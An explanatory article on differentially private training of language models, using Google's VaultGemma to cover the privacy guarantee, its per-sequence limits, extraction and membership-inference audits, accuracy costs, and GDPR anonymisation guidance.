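In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a language model with about a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which it had trained from scratch with differential privacy. The definition, as McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, give it, compares two data sets *D* and *D*′ that differ in one unit, such as one person's record. A training procedure *A* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *O* of possible outcomes,

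Pr[*A*(*D*) ∈ *O*] ≤ exp(ε) × Pr[*A*(*D*′) ∈ *O*] + δ.

Training involves chance, so the same data can produce different models. The inequality means that adding or removing one unit can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most exp(ε), apart from a small allowance δ.

*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports a differential privacy guarantee of ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words). Since e² ≈ 7.4, training on one more sequence can make any output at most about 7.4 times as likely, ignoring the tiny δ.

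Suppose a model that has never seen a certain ten-digit phone number has a 1 in 10 billion chance of producing it in response to some prompt. If one training sequence contains the number, the probability can rise to at most 7.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ + 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 1.2 billion, so the number is still safe.

The limit is looser for someone who only wants to know whether a sequence was in the training data. Studying the model can multiply that person's odds of being right by at most 7.4. Someone who starts out 50% sure that the sequence was included could become at most 88% sure, and someone who starts at 1% could reach about 7%.

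### How training keeps to the limit

Ordinary training repeatedly takes a batch of examples, works out for each one how to change the parameters to reduce the model's error (the gradient), and moves the parameters by the average. Private training modifies this procedure:

1. The program picks each batch at random. VaultGemma's batches held about 518,000 sequences. With 13 trillion tokens of training data, each sequence had roughly a 1 in 25,000 chance of entering any given batch.
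2. It clips each sequence's gradient, which means shortening it if its length exceeds a limit, here taken as 1. An unusual sequence can no longer pull harder than the others.
3. It adds up the clipped gradients and adds random noise to every parameter. For VaultGemma the noise had a standard deviation of 0.614 times the clipping limit.
4. It updates the model and repeats, in this case 100,000 times.
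5. A "privacy accountant", a program that calculates how much all the steps together could reveal, gives the total ε. Engineers usually run it beforehand to find the least noise that stays within their limit.

Across a billion parameters, the noise added in one step has a length of about 0.614 × √10⁹ ≈ 19,000. One sequence contributes a length of at most 1, but half a million sequences contributing in the same direction can add up to 518,000, so the model can still learn common patterns. An attacker who knew the exact direction of one sequence's contribution could ignore most of the noise. Random batches also matter because they keep the attacker from knowing which steps used that sequence.

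This guarantee is unusually complete as a requirement because it has a measure and a limit, and it needs no confidence level, since ε comes from a proof rather than a sample. But the proof applies only if the training program worked as the privacy accounting assumes. Sinha and McKenna (2025) mention in *VaultGemma*, a post on Google's research blog, that the team first loaded its data in uniform batches and had to switch to random ones to get the best guarantee. An outside auditor cannot determine ε from the finished model, and so needs the code and the training logs. NIST has published guidelines for evaluating such guarantees, and warns that a lack of standards makes differential privacy harder to use well.

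### When one person fills many sequences

Google's privacy guarantee applies to individual sequences rather than to people. Google's engineers split long documents into several sequences. They could also include the same document up to seven times, and they counted each copy as a separate unit.

If a phone number occurs in *k* sequences, the standard rule for groups multiplies ε by *k*, and δ grows quickly as well. For the number from before, the limits are:

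| Sequences containing the number | Largest factor, exp(2*k*) | Highest possible chance that the model produces it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 1 in 1.2 billion |
| 3 | 403 | 1 in 21 million |
| 7 | 1.2 million | 1 in 7,000 |
| 10 | 485 million | 1 in 18 |
| 12 | 26 billion | no limit |

These figures are upper bounds rather than predictions, and a more detailed calculation could lower them. But someone whose number appears on a dozen web pages can't rely on the published figures. Sinha and McKenna acknowledge that VaultGemma can generally supply a fact that many sequences contain. They say protecting each user would be better where it is clear which data belong to whom.

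A bank that trains a model on customers' letters is in that position. It could clip the combined contribution of each customer's letters, so that someone who wrote forty times gets the same protection as someone who wrote once. *Mind the Privacy Unit!* (2024) tests this kind of guarantee for language models, and *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to making synthetic data, recommends a privacy unit of a user or larger whenever possible. Protecting customers rather than letters requires more noise for the same ε, since a bank has far fewer customers than letters.

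Even then, private information can remain unprotected, because an email is commonly treated as belonging only to its sender. If a woman writes to the bank about her husband's gambling debts, removing everything he wrote would not remove his secret. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) therefore argues that "protecting a specific unit of data is not the same as protecting privacy".

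### Attacking the model instead

Testers can also run an extraction test on a finished model, in which they give it the beginning of a training text and check whether it continues the text word for word. Sinha and colleagues did this with about a million samples, prompting with 50 tokens and comparing the output with the next 50. VaultGemma reproduced none of the samples, even approximately, while every Gemma model trained without differential privacy reproduced some. By the 3/*p* rule, zero reproductions in a million tries implies a reproduction rate below about 3 in a million for samples chosen this way.

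Diwan, Wang and Alabi, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, used a different sample of 14,460 passages that each occur at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of text, and have only one continuation there. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, and 9.8% when it had five attempts at each. It once correctly produced the second half of a SHA-1 hash, a string of seemingly random characters that it could hardly have guessed.

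The guarantee allows much more than this for text that occurs five times, so this isn't a breach. It shows how much the result of an extraction test depends on who picks the samples. Differential privacy probably still helped, since Gemma 2 2B, which Google trained on the same data mixture, completed 10.9%. But that model is twice as large, and larger models tend to memorise more.

Diwan and colleagues also asked VaultGemma for the contact details of people with common first names. In 2 of 200 answers, they found details that matched a real person. They can't tell whether these came from the training data, and a model that combines common names with plausible employers will sometimes match a real person by chance.

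In a membership-inference test, the tester only has to guess whether a given text was in the training data. A common score is the AUC, the chance that the attack ranks a random text from the training data above a random text from outside it. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect attack scores 1. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025) trained many reference models for comparison and attacked models of up to a billion parameters. Their attacks worked, but the AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings.

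VaultGemma's guarantee would allow an attack with an AUC of up to e²/(1 + e²) ≈ 0.88, which is higher than Hayes and colleagues achieved with strong attacks in practical settings. The proof is still useful because it sets an upper limit on how much the model leaks per sequence under any attack, including future ones. A failed attack shows only that this particular attack didn't work. A successful one sets a lower limit on leakage, and the true amount lies somewhere between that limit and the proven upper one.

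The two checks are also useful together, because an attack can show that a claimed guarantee is false. With ε = 2, an attacker who wrongly flags 1% of outside texts as training data can correctly identify at most 7.4% of the texts that were used in training. If a tester reliably identified 20% at the same error rate, the training code would have a bug.

### What privacy costs

Google compared VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary model of similar size, and with the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2, from 2019. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

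| Benchmark | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (recalling facts) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| ARC-easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing the likeliest continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 62.0 | 68.8 | 61.8 |

Sinha and colleagues conclude that privately trained models are now about as useful as ordinary models from five years earlier. The loss is largest for recalling facts, which makes sense because the method is supposed to hide facts that occur in only one sequence. Gemma 3 is a newer design, so not all of the difference is due to privacy.

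Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) made a closer comparison in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*. They had models write encyclopedia articles and used software to check each claim. On science topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were right, compared with 50.3% for Gemma 2 2B. GPT-2 reached 39.1%, although its training data were older than the articles used for checking. The software often disagreed with human judges, but in a separate test the humans also found more errors in a privately trained model's text.

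The errors matter because a privately trained model can produce wrong answers as well as omit what it failed to learn. Ramesh and colleagues found that the noise spreads probability over more possible next words, including wrong ones. In another experiment, they trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country. Without privacy, the model learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. At ε = 13 or below, it learned none, even those that appeared 60 times per pass. VaultGemma learned some facts at ε = 2 with enormous batches, so the threshold doesn't apply to every model, but a bank with a small collection of letters could face the same problem as GPT-2.

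McKenna and colleagues found that more computing power sometimes hardly helps unless the developer also has more data or accepts a larger ε. The best model for a given computing budget is typically at least ten times smaller with differential privacy than without it.

### When the law calls a model anonymous

An anonymous model falls outside the GDPR. In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (December 2024), the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates the national authorities, explained how to assess whether a model is anonymous. For every person whose data went into the training, the likelihood that somebody extracts those data directly from the model must be "insignificant", and so must the likelihood that somebody obtains them through queries, on purpose or by accident. Authorities have to consider all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use.

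The EDPB names differential privacy as a technique authorities should look for, but treats no single technique as conclusive. It accepts a passed attack test as evidence of resistance to that attack only. A developer should document both kinds of check, including who ran the tests and how.

Google's guarantee limits a ratio for each sequence, while the EDPB's legal test requires a low absolute likelihood for each person but gives no number for it. A chance of 1 in 1.2 billion is surely insignificant, but 1 in 7,000 may not be for a public model that people can query millions of times. On a literal reading of the test, VaultGemma would probably fail however small its ε, because a model that can name a head of government because the name appears in thousands of training sequences already provides personal data from them.

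A newer draft, the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), comes closer to differential privacy. It was open for comment until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). The draft suggests comparing a result made with a person's data to one made without it. If an observer can draw the same conclusion about the person from both, the conclusion doesn't come from that person's data. The second result leaves out *all* data relating to the person, which would include the wife's letter about the debts.

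No bank could retrain a language model once per customer to make this comparison. Differential privacy with the customer as the unit would limit the difference for all of them at once, so the bank could write:

*The contractor shall train the model with ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 10⁻⁷, treating all letters from or about one customer as one unit. An auditor shall recompute ε from the code and logs. The auditor shall also add letters from 300 invented customers with random account numbers before training, and the finished model shall complete none of these numbers when given the text before them.*

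If the model completes none of the 300, the auditor can be 95% confident that this attack succeeds no more than about 1% of the time. Finding every letter *about* a customer will be the hardest part. The bank also needs a minimum accuracy for the model's answers.

### Consent, purpose and the customer's next message

A model can meet this requirement even if the bank had no right to use the letters, because differential privacy only limits what the model reveals. It does not establish that customers agreed to the training or that the bank had another legal basis for it. Under the EDPB's opinion, if a developer trains a model unlawfully but makes it truly anonymous, the original breach should not affect the lawfulness of using the model later.

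The guarantee also doesn't restrict the purpose for which the data is used. If customers wrote to complain about fees, the bank could use their letters to train a model that sells them loans, and ε would be the same. The guarantee also leaves general patterns intact. In the EDPB's example, a bank learns from anonymous records that people with certain attributes often fail to repay, and rates a new applicant with those attributes as a high risk. The applicant was never in the data, so their privacy in this sense is perfect, but they may still be refused the loan.

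Google's guarantee covers only the data used to train VaultGemma. The model's information page, Google's *vaultgemma-1b*, suggests fine-tuning the model on sensitive data in fields such as finance. If the bank fine-tunes it on customers' letters by ordinary training, the guarantee does not cover those letters. It also does not cover a payslip that a customer pastes into a chat with the finished model. The GDPR applies to that payslip even if the model is anonymous, and the bank needs separate requirements for who can read the conversation and when to delete it.
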